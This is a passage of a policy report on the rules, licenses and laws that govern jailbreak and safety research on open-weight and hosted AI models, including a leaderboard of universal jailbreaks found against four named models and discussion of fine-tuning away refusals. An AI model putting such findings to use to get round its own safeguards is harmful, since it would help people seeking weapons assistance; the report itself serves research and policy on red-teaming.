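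The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They first tried every attack on eight requests per area and dropped any attack that failed on more than half, then repeated this with 24 new requests. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of an area's 72 requests.

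| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.5 in at least one area, and nearly half were on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a universal jailbreak cost $24 in Grok's weakest area. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that finding one for either of the other two models would cost at least $14,000, if one exists among attacks of this kind.

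The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. When people checked 600 of the answers, they found that the automated judge had missed 24% of the real successes and wrongly counted only 2% of the failures. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted a large set of common attacks, but their zeros don't show that they are secure. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more but can be particularly effective against well-defended models. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, and their prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

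FAR.AI also has ties to AI developers. Adam Gleave, who heads it and co-wrote the study, says it tests unreleased models for many of the leading developers. Those ties seem unlikely to explain differences as large as these.

The study's first round alone took 60,000 attempts on each model, and an ordinary customer who sent that many requests for help with weapons could expect a ban. Gleave points out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and that safe harbors may not clearly cover it. A company with weak safeguards can therefore discourage people from documenting the weaknesses.

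Timm and colleagues also used open models in their test of hosted ones. One drafted harmful requests, and three others rated them because hosted models often refused to. Strict rules on open models would have made this test harder.

### Capability as the dividing line

Toh and Jain would base access on what a system can do instead of how its developer releases it. This is appealing because a small, old model can do little damage whether a student downloads it or uses it through an API, and a very capable one could do a lot either way. Rules based on release mode can also leave gaps. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones. Yet Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes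 into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

However, capability is hard to reduce to one number. On Epoch's general index, gpt-oss-120b scored 9 points below GPT-5, which came out the same week, but it nearly matched a closed model in OpenAI's biorisk comparison. A threshold based on general ability might have put it in a lower class than its knowledge of biology warranted. Regulators would need separate tests for each kind of danger and would have to account for what fine-tuning can add.

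Capability is also a poor predictor of how well a model's safeguards work. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that it explains only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and he attributes improvements to engineering effort. FAR.AI's results fit this. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are less than 2 points apart on Epoch AI's index, but Timm and colleagues found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.5. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* allows higher risk thresholds for hosted models on the assumption that their safeguards reduce some of the risk, but that assumption looks doubtful for two of the four companies.

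A model's capability is a better guide than its release mode to how much harm a finding could do, and so to how carefully researchers should handle it. Release mode determines who can enforce a rule and whether anyone can repair the flaw. If a model is weak, there is little reason to restrict a student studying it, whether it is open-weight or hosted. If it is as capable as GLM-5.3, she could still be free to attack her own copy, but she would need to handle a modified version or a new attack as carefully as a finding about a hosted model of similar capability.

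## What may researchers do to an open-weight model?

The developer who publishes a model's weights also writes its license, and the licenses in use in 2026 differ on whether researchers may train a model to stop refusing requests. A student who does this to her copy of Llama may be breaking Meta's license, although Meta has no way to detect it. The license for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, permits the same retraining.

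### The terms of four licenses

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* allows users to modify the model, and to redistribute it if they pass on a copy of the agreement and display the words "Built with Llama". But Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids them to do anything "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", with no exception for research. This clearly covers training away the model's refusals and probably covers jailbreak prompts too. The policy also forbids generating malicious code, so a researcher who tests whether Llama 4 will write malware breaks the policy if it does.

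The ban also covers helping others remove safeguards. A research group could publish a version with extra defenses, as Che and colleagues did with models derived from Llama 3, but could not publish one after removing its refusals.

Researchers and academic institutions can ask Meta for an exception if its terms prohibit their plans. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites them to send a detailed request, which it considers case by case. It gives no criteria or deadline.

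Meta grants no rights in its multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals who live in the European Union or companies based there. Both of the Llama 4 models that Meta has published are multimodal, so a student living in Berlin has no license to experiment on them for her own purposes. She may use someone else's product that contains Llama 4, and she could work on the weights as an employee of an American company.

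The chip company NVIDIA also publishes open-weight models and has repeatedly changed its terms. Under its April 2025 terms, a user automatically lost her rights if she bypassed or weakened a safety guardrail. That October, NVIDIA (2025) softened the clause in its *Open Model License Agreement*, so that she loses her rights only if she does this "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". A court would probably not find a locked-down computer substantially similar to the refusals a researcher has removed from a model, though she might argue that it is an appropriate substitute.

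The October clause also covers anyone who reduces a guardrail's effectiveness, even unintentionally. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a user could lose her license by accident. Meta's clause covers only intentional removal.

In April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) published a new *Open Model Agreement* with an irrevocable grant of rights and no guardrail clause. In August, it released *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) under another license, OpenMDW 1.1. A researcher who compares several NVIDIA models may therefore have to follow different rules for each.

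Moonshot AI asks much less of researchers. The license on its *Kimi-K3* page lets anyone "fine-tune, or otherwise modify the Software" and distribute the result, and it contains no clause about safeguards. Its conditions are mostly commercial. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months, and very large products must display the model's name. Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the license for the previous model, K2, added only the naming requirement to a standard permissive license.

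Using that permission would be expensive, though. Willison says the files total 1.56 terabytes. In 2025, Solaiman and colleagues used a price of about $32,000 for a chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. At that price, the chips needed just to load the model would cost about $384,000, and fine-tuning would take more.

Meta has become more permissive. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard software license. The license lets users modify and redistribute the model for any purpose if they keep the legal notices and mark the files they changed. Researchers may therefore strip the model's safeguards, which Meta forbids them to do with a model it released in 2025.

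| License | Removing safeguards for research | Sharing the altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 (Muse Glimmer) | Allowed | Allowed, with notices and changes marked |
| Kimi K3 License | Allowed | Allowed, with the license notice and extra terms for large businesses |
| NVIDIA Open Model License, October 2025 | Only with a similar guardrail in its place | Only with a similar guardrail in its place |
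| Llama 4 license and use policy | Forbidden unless Meta agrees | Forbidden unless Meta agrees |

Clauses unrelated to safeguards can also affect researchers. Both of NVIDIA's agreements require users to cover the company against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of a model. If a researcher posts an altered model and someone sues NVIDIA over it, she or her university could have to pay.

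The *Modified MIT License* (2025) from Mistral AI, a French developer, gives no rights to people whose employer has a monthly revenue above $20 million. Many research universities take in more than that. Read literally, the license excludes their professors but not students who aren't on the payroll, though Mistral presumably had companies in mind.

### Download gates and repository rules

Some developers require users to fill out a form before downloading a model. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, users must provide contact details and agree to the terms to access a "gated" model, and the developer decides whether approval is automatic. Meta gates its Llama models this way.

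The form for downloading Llama gives Meta a record that a named person accepted its terms. It does little to limit who gets the model, because the license lets that person pass the files on to anyone, along with a copy of the agreement. Users have reposted Llama models on pages that don't require the form.

Someone who downloads a reposted copy of a Llama model is still supposed to follow Meta's rules. Under the Llama 4 license, using the files counts as accepting the agreement, and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* makes the acceptable use policy part of the contract. It is less certain that a court would enforce these terms, because it isn't settled whether copyright protects model weights. Without copyright, Meta would have to show that a person who never clicked "I Accept" had made a contract with it.

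Repositories have their own rules. Hugging Face bans malicious software and unlawful material, such as child sexual abuse imagery. It also has a label for models unsuitable for some audiences. Uploaders can optionally record which model theirs derives from, which helps others trace a modified version to its source.

Automated scanning mainly protects people who download models from security threats. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes Guardian, a scanning tool that works with Hugging Face and has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of models. Guardian looks for problems such as backdoors and code that attacks the user's computer. A model that never refuses would pass, and uploaders openly advertise such models as "uncensored".

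Hugging Face sometimes acts against a model because of its output. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model on posts from a notoriously offensive section of the forum 4chan and uploaded it. Hugging Face restricted downloads and then disabled them, but it could not recall the copies people already had.

### When someone breaks the terms

Meta tried a much stricter license first. In February 2023 it offered the weights of the original LLaMA for noncommercial research only, and decided on each researcher's application individually. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, and GitHub removed a tool for downloading the weights. But by then the files were circulating through peer-to-peer networks, which had no host to send a notice to.

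The license controlled who received LLaMA from Meta, but not who received it from those recipients. It still had some effect, because companies could not lawfully build products on LLaMA and had to wait for Llama 2, which allowed commercial use.

Özcan and colleagues cite a later case as evidence that license terms offer little security. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorized. It could do little else, because the researchers already had the weights and were beyond the practical reach of American courts. Within days, Meta announced an exception to the prohibition for US defense agencies and their contractors.

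That case became known because the researchers had published a paper. Meta asks the public to report other violations by email, so enforcement mainly affects people who work openly, such as academics.

A license still binds institutions with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and a university may refuse to approve a project that breaches it. Moonshot's terms for large hosting companies are probably easier to enforce than Meta's ban on removing safeguards, because those companies advertise their services and can be sued for the fees.

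A restrictive license also gives a developer grounds to ask a repository to remove a modified model. Moonshot has given up this option for Kimi K3, so if someone posts a version that helps with weapons, the company would have to argue that the uploader broke the law or the repository's rules.

A license can't prevent someone from removing a model's refusals. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers build their policies into models by filtering the training data and by training models to refuse what the policy prohibits. In a downloaded model, those refusals are the only part of the policy that works without anyone's cooperation, and fine-tuning removes them.

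### Law and government policy

Governments have mostly regulated developers and companies that offer AI services. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and businesses that build on the model. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but not from the other two.

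The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including adversarially, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

Publishing the weights isn't enough to qualify for the exemption either. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission excluded models whose licenses limit them to research, restrict use above a certain number of users or require separate commercial licenses for some uses. Llama 4 and Kimi K3 would probably both be excluded.

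Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognizes how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. The code emphasizes safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to later users.

The EU AI Act places few burdens on researchers. It exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 128 examples, the most that Che and colleagues used in an attack, takes far less.

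The United States considered restricting open weights and decided against it. In a July 2024 report, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open models.

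By late 2026 American policy still favored open weights, at least those of American companies. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. The voluntary testing framework that followed in August excludes open models, but *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, says they might be reviewed later if their abilities increase sharply. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security also omits open-weight AI.

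US officials are more worried about Chinese models, and have considered making American companies disclose publicly that they use them, according to a Reuters story in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found in mid-October that the government had not put the models' developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named on it. Zhou instead describes bans on government purchases, which could affect researchers in government laboratories.

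The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

China's Interim Measures of 2023 apply to both open and closed models, but they cover only services to the public in China, so a laboratory that attacks a model without offering it to anyone falls outside them. Özcan and colleagues say the measures deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing for dangerous abilities. They also mention doubts about whether the Chinese government will keep tolerating open releases of Chinese companies' best models.

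### Downloads for verified researchers

Under these policies, a developer can either publish a powerful model's weights for everyone or keep them private. Özcan and colleagues propose a middle option: most models could stay open, but a model that crosses a defined danger threshold and still has clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers. These researchers would have to meet security standards, as users of controlled genomic data already do.

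The obvious objection is that one leaked copy ends the restriction. Meta restricted LLaMA's first release in much the same way, and the weights leaked in about a week. Meta asked for less security than Özcan and colleagues have in mind, but even with better security at each institution, the chance of a leak grows with the number of institutions. Suppose each has a 1-in-200 chance of leaking the weights within six months, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with 20 institutions, 39% with 100, and 92% with 500. The real probabilities are unknown, and thieves would look for the institution with the weakest security.

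Restricting downloads can be useful even if the weights eventually leak. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by about half a year, so the weights may only need to stay secure for that long before other developers publish a similar model. A program with 20 careful institutions could plausibly manage this. But it would shut out most students and independent researchers, whose freedom to study models is one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

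Technical protections might eventually help. Özcan and colleagues mention watermarks that could trace a leaked copy, encryption that would let only authorized users modify a model, and training that makes safeguards harder to remove, but they accept that these methods are immature. Hossain and colleagues later attacked five specially defended models and overcame the safeguards in all of them.

Even without a leak, a restricted tier has little effect on misuse if a competitor gives an equally dangerous model to everyone. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Opus 4 private and warned that the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. These benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous.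 Because one developer can undo another's restriction, Özcan and colleagues want common standards across countries, but the American and Chinese policies of 2026 are far from that.

### Sandboxed environments

Özcan and colleagues would also let researchers work in sandboxes, isolated environments where they can use a model without getting its weights. Sandboxes address the leak objection better than vetting does, because a careless researcher has no copy of the weights to leak, though the operator still has to prevent anyone from reconstructing them.

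A sandboxed model gives a researcher deeper access than an ordinary hosted model, but the operator can still monitor her work and end the project. If the operator is also the developer, it may be reluctant to allow an experiment that could embarrass it. A university or public institute would be a more credible operator, but it would need funding for computers and staff.

For a model too dangerous to publish, a sandbox seems the better default, with downloads only for the few projects that need their own copy. Neither arrangement makes sense for a model like Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can already download. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release. Outside researchers would then have only the access that the companies hosting those models allow.

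## What may researchers do to a hosted model without special permission?

A researcher with an ordinary account may study how a hosted model behaves but may not try to defeat its safeguards. The student could send a company's API thousands of harmless medical questions and count the wrong answers. But if she sends the jailbreak prompts she tried on Llama, she breaks the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok. Any exceptions in those terms are for people the company has approved.

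### The terms on safeguards, bots and reverse engineering

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside Europe, forbid them to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, for businesses and API customers, contains the same ban. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override both documents if there is a conflict, contain no exception for research.

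Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Google's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, forbid "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" outside Google's own testing programs. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) exempts members of an "official Red Team" and anyone with the company's written consent. An older version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, required only the company's "official blessing", not written consent.

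In early 2024, Meta's terms also prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around safety guardrails, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues.

| Company | Bypassing safeguards | Automated querying | Reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbidden | No automated extraction from ChatGPT; API customers may extract data only as the service permits | Forbidden |
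| Anthropic | Forbidden without prior authorization | Allowed through the API, otherwise only with explicit permission | Forbidden |
| Google | Forbidden outside its own testing programs | Forbidden where a web page's machine-readable instructions disallow it (2024 terms) | Forbidden if meant to extract proprietary information (2024 terms) |
| SpaceXSI | Forbidden without written consent or a place on its red team | No unauthorized bots or scripts | Forbidden |

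It is sometimes unclear what counts as bypassing a safeguard. The student might ask a harmful question in plain words to see whether the model refuses. Anthropic gives "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as an example of bypassing its guardrails, which could cover even that. Counting how often a model wrongly refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous is more clearly allowed. Some of those questions may set off a classifier, but Anthropic says that being blocked isn't in itself a violation.

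The rules on automation push large experiments toward the API. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid scripts on the Claude app unless Anthropic explicitly permits them, while customers with an API key may use scripts. This is only an inconvenience for most studies, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to measure the product the public uses, because an app may have filters that the API lacks.

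The terms also limit what researchers can do with a hosted model's outputs. Some researchers train a small local model to imitate a hosted one, then study the imitation. OpenAI forbids using outputs to develop competing models, which probably still allows an imitation that is kept inside the lab. Anthropic forbids training any AI model on its models' outputs without authorization.

Anthropic's policy has an exception for authorized security research on other software, such as the hospital analyst's test, but the exception doesn't cover jailbreaks of Claude. If Claude blocks her work, the analyst can apply for adjusted safeguards through a verification program.

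Anthropic's consumer terms bar users from doing anything that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". This could cover research that involves no jailbreak, because an accurate paper about a dangerous flaw could easily harm the company's reputation. Anthropic may never have used the clause this way, but it would concern a cautious university lawyer.

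### Blocks, suspensions and legal threats

Enforcement usually starts with software. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes automated systems and human review that look for, among other things, attempts to get around safety protections. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, classifiers check for abuse first, and Google may log a customer's prompts if the classifiers find something that needs investigation. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google also records when a paying customer's requests trigger a safety filter. A researcher who runs a standard set of harmful prompts therefore produces much the same records as someone who wants the answers.

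The company may then act against the account. Anthropic lists warnings, throttling, limits, suspension and termination. OpenAI may also suspend a user who has broken no rule if her use "could cause risk or harm" to the company or anyone else. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) lets the company close an account without notice, at its sole discretion and generally without a refund. OpenAI and SpaceXSI tell suspended users where to send an appeal, but their terms give no criteria or deadline for deciding it.

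A suspended researcher can lose much more than one experiment. Anthropic forbids using another account to get around a ban, and SpaceXSI bars anyone it has previously removed. ConductAtlas notes that Google may suspend or terminate a violator's whole Google Account, which for many people includes their email and files.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026). That is nearly 8,000 a day, so software presumably makes most of the decisions. The total covers every kind of violation and does not show how many of the users were researchers.

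Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending researchers most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, which makes the claim hard to check. They describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 authors. After he showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material, the company repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

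Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten more than suspension, telling users who knowingly infringed copyright at its expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The paper's other examples of legal action come from neighboring fields. Companies have threatened and sued computer security researchers, and more than 100 researchers said in a 2023 survey that they had stopped studying the social network X, many for fear of a lawsuit. OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of hacking ChatGPT, but did so while defending itself against the newspaper's copyright suit.

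A lawsuit could still be expensive for a researcher who lost. Anthropic's and SpaceXSI's consumer terms require individual users to cover the company's costs, including legal fees, if they break the terms. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organizations, which would include a university.

### What seven developers offered in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers on eight criteria. They looked at each company's leading system at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.

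| Criterion | Companies that met it | Companies that partly met it |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Cohere | |
| Access to more than final outputs | OpenAI, Meta | |
| Program for researchers | OpenAI, Meta | Anthropic (unclear for Cohere) |
| Bug bounty for security flaws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | |
| Legal safe harbor | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere |
| Explains how it enforces its rules | OpenAI, Anthropic | |
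| Gives users a reason for enforcement | None | Google, Inflection |
| Appeals process | OpenAI, Inflection, Midjourney | |

The safe harbors at Anthropic and Meta gave some protection to researchers who found traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to an account or a way to read other customers' conversations, but not to those who got the chatbot to write hate speech. Both companies also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith and so qualified for protection.

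Cohere, a Canadian developer, had no formal safe harbor but was more permissive in practice. Its usage policy allowed adversarial attacks if the researcher reported any prohibited output immediately and used it only to document the attack.

The paper also says the rules lead some researchers to study milder attacks than they otherwise would, or to stick to text because harmful images attract more attention. Some show their findings only to friends, which makes the work harder to reproduce. Longpre and colleagues also report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps an applicant get into its research programs.

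These observations come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors admit that this sample leaves out everyone who was deterred from the work, so it may understate the problem. It may also exaggerate it, because people who have lost accounts have reason to dislike the rules. The table is better evidence because readers can check it against the companies' policies.

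Most of the research they knew of used Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's hosted ones. Researchers used Llama partly because nobody could close their accounts for attacking a local copy. They used OpenAI's models because those were capable and widely used, and because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. So researchers chose what to study partly by how likely they were to get into trouble.

### Legal and technical safe harbors

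Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would agree not to sue them. Under a technical safe harbor, it would agree not to suspend their accounts, or at least to review suspensions fairly. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a project by closing the researcher's account.

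Under the proposed legal promise, the company would treat the research as authorized under computer-crime law and waive any terms of service that forbid it. It would also not claim that the researcher had illegally circumvented its protections. If someone else sued her over the work, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

In return, she would test only the systems the company had put in scope and leave other people's data alone. She would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The proposal's most important condition is that the company must not be the only one to judge whether she acted in good faith.

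Companies could keep the technical promise by letting universities or other outside bodies approve researchers in advance. Each body would get its own API keys, so the company could trace any misuse to the institution that vouched for the user. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. A company that wants to keep control of access could instead explain its suspensions and offer an appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

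The paper's appendix combines the two. Researchers would register their names, API keys, topics and timetable before starting. If the company's software flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and check whether the prompts matched the plan. They could suspend an unregistered account, while a registered researcher could appeal and get a decision within about 30 days.

This design favors researchers affiliated with institutions, since one of its tests is whether the account belongs to a recognized research organization. Southen, the artist whose suspensions are the paper's main example, might well have failed that test. An appeal based on what a researcher did would serve independent researchers better, but would take reviewers longer than checking an affiliation.

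### Impostors

Someone who wants help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection under a safe harbor depends on a person's conduct, regardless of who they are. Anyone found in a later investigation to have broken the law or ignored the rules on reporting flaws loses that protection. Longpre and colleagues also expect registration and checks with a supervisor to exclude the vast majority of malicious users.

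This reply is convincing for the legal promise. The promise doesn't protect a scammer who never reports a flaw, so the company can still sue him. The company also gives up little by making the promise, since suing academics was never its main defense against scammers.

The reply is weaker for the technical promise, because an investigation may come too late. If a company switched off its classifiers for a registered impostor, he would still have the dangerous answers even if the company exposed him a month later.

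A company could avoid most of this danger by continuing to block harmful answers while promising not to ban the researcher for triggering the blocks. She would still learn how well the public service resists attack. But bans are also a safeguard, because finding a jailbreak can take many attempts, and an impostor protected from bans could keep trying.

It therefore seems reasonable to offer the legal promise to everyone and the technical one to people who register. Longpre and colleagues don't divide the promises this way, though their appendix comes close. They accept that some people will judge the risk of misuse differently and that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

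### Changes since the proposal

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor in January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues called this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, although they found its scope ambiguous. OpenAI's 2026 terms of use and service terms don't mention the protection, so a student who reads only those would conclude that her research is forbidden.

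Longpre and colleagues could not find an appeals process at Anthropic in 2024, but the company's consumer terms of October 2025 direct suspended users to one. This is a modest step toward a technical safe harbor, since a fair appeal is part of what Longpre and colleagues proposed. Anthropic still requires permission before anyone attempts a jailbreak.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who co-wrote the paper, took its argument to US policymakers in June 2024. They wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

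In January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne (2026) tried to provide a common standard with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. The framework extends a statement for traditional software, which Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* dates to 2022. According to CyberScoop, the new framework also covers AI safety research and work on unintended behaviors and outputs that can affect security, which makes it broader than the security-only promises of 2024.

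HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page, which explains the general standard, excludes research done for extortion and advises researchers to ask before trying anything borderline. It says that if a company and a researcher disagree about good faith, both should look to common practice in security research. The researcher can therefore appeal to more than the company's own judgment, although the page names nobody to settle the dispute. HackerOne wrote the framework, but it protects a researcher who attacks a hosted model only if the company that owns the model has adopted it.

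### The law in the United States and Britain

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. The law is hardly relevant to the student's experiments on Llama, which run on a university machine that she has permission to use. When she prompts a hosted chatbot, she uses the company's computers, so the company decides what access to authorize.

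Breaking a company's terms isn't automatically a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse access they already have. A student who sends a forbidden prompt from a valid account seems closer to misusing her access. If her prompt led an AI agent to open another customer's files, the case against her would be stronger. Longpre and colleagues call the legal analysis of attacks on AI models complicated.

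A researcher's legal position probably gets worse after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company had acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook's computers after being told to stop. A suspended researcher who opens a new account to finish her experiment would be taking a similar risk. A company that sues under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000, and it might try to include the cost of investigating what she did.

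In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors that they should not charge good-faith security research under this law. The policy covers someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", takes care to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to promote security or safety. It doesn't stop companies from suing or states from prosecuting under their own laws, and a later administration could withdraw it.

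The policy fits some AI flaws badly. A jailbreak that reveals another customer's data is clearly a security flaw, but it is much less clear that giving worse advice to users with foreign names is one. Longpre and colleagues had to broaden the department's definition to include any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy prohibits. Good faith is no defense to some other crimes. Generating sexual images of children, for example, can be illegal even for someone testing whether a model will do it.

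The other important statute is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A company might argue that its safeguards are such measures and that a jailbreak circumvents them. Violators can be sued, and they can face criminal charges if they acted willfully and for profit. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One exemption already covers much traditional security research.

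In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption from Section 1201 to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI, and the proposal later grew to include other trustworthiness research. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported protecting such work, but the Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. The Copyright Office agreed that the research mattered but concluded that companies' control over their own platforms, not Section 1201, caused the researchers' difficulties. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing an account. The office suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

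The refusal didn't make jailbreaking illegal, because the rulemaking grants exemptions and doesn't decide whether a particular act breaks the law. Researchers face the same legal uncertainty as before, at least until the next round of exemptions in 2027. The office's reasoning also supports the case for a technical safe harbor, since only the company can promise to leave an account open.

Britain's Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a defense for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities under certain safeguards. A defense that covered only security vulnerabilities would leave the same gap for AI research as the American policy does.

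## What may vetted researchers do on hosted models?

A company can let a researcher attack its model's safeguards, or let her use the model for offensive security work on other systems. OpenAI and Anthropic handle the two through separate programs, and approval for one kind of work doesn't cover the other.

### Bounties for jailbreaks

The most direct way to get permission to jailbreak a hosted model is an invitation to a bug bounty. Anthropic opened a bounty program through HackerOne in August 2024, offering up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It asked experienced AI security researchers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks to apply for an invitation. In May 2025 it raised the top reward to $25,000 for a round testing classifiers it hadn't yet released.

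OpenAI ran similar bounties on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025. It invited biology red-teamers it already trusted and considered applications from others. All participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten of its chemical and biological test questions with one jailbreak.

Participants in these bounties see little more than an ordinary customer does. They send prompts and read the answers, sometimes from an unreleased system. Unlike ordinary customers, they can send hundreds of harmful requests without losing their accounts.

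Choosing participants by reputation may not produce a better test. In late 2024, 183 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak. The following February, Anthropic put a newer version online for anyone to attack for about a week. Of the 339 people who took part, four got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The comparison isn't fair, because the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable and Anthropic had tuned the newer version to refuse fewer. But the public round shows that a company can learn from participants without vetting each of them, at least on a demonstration system with a fixed set of questions.

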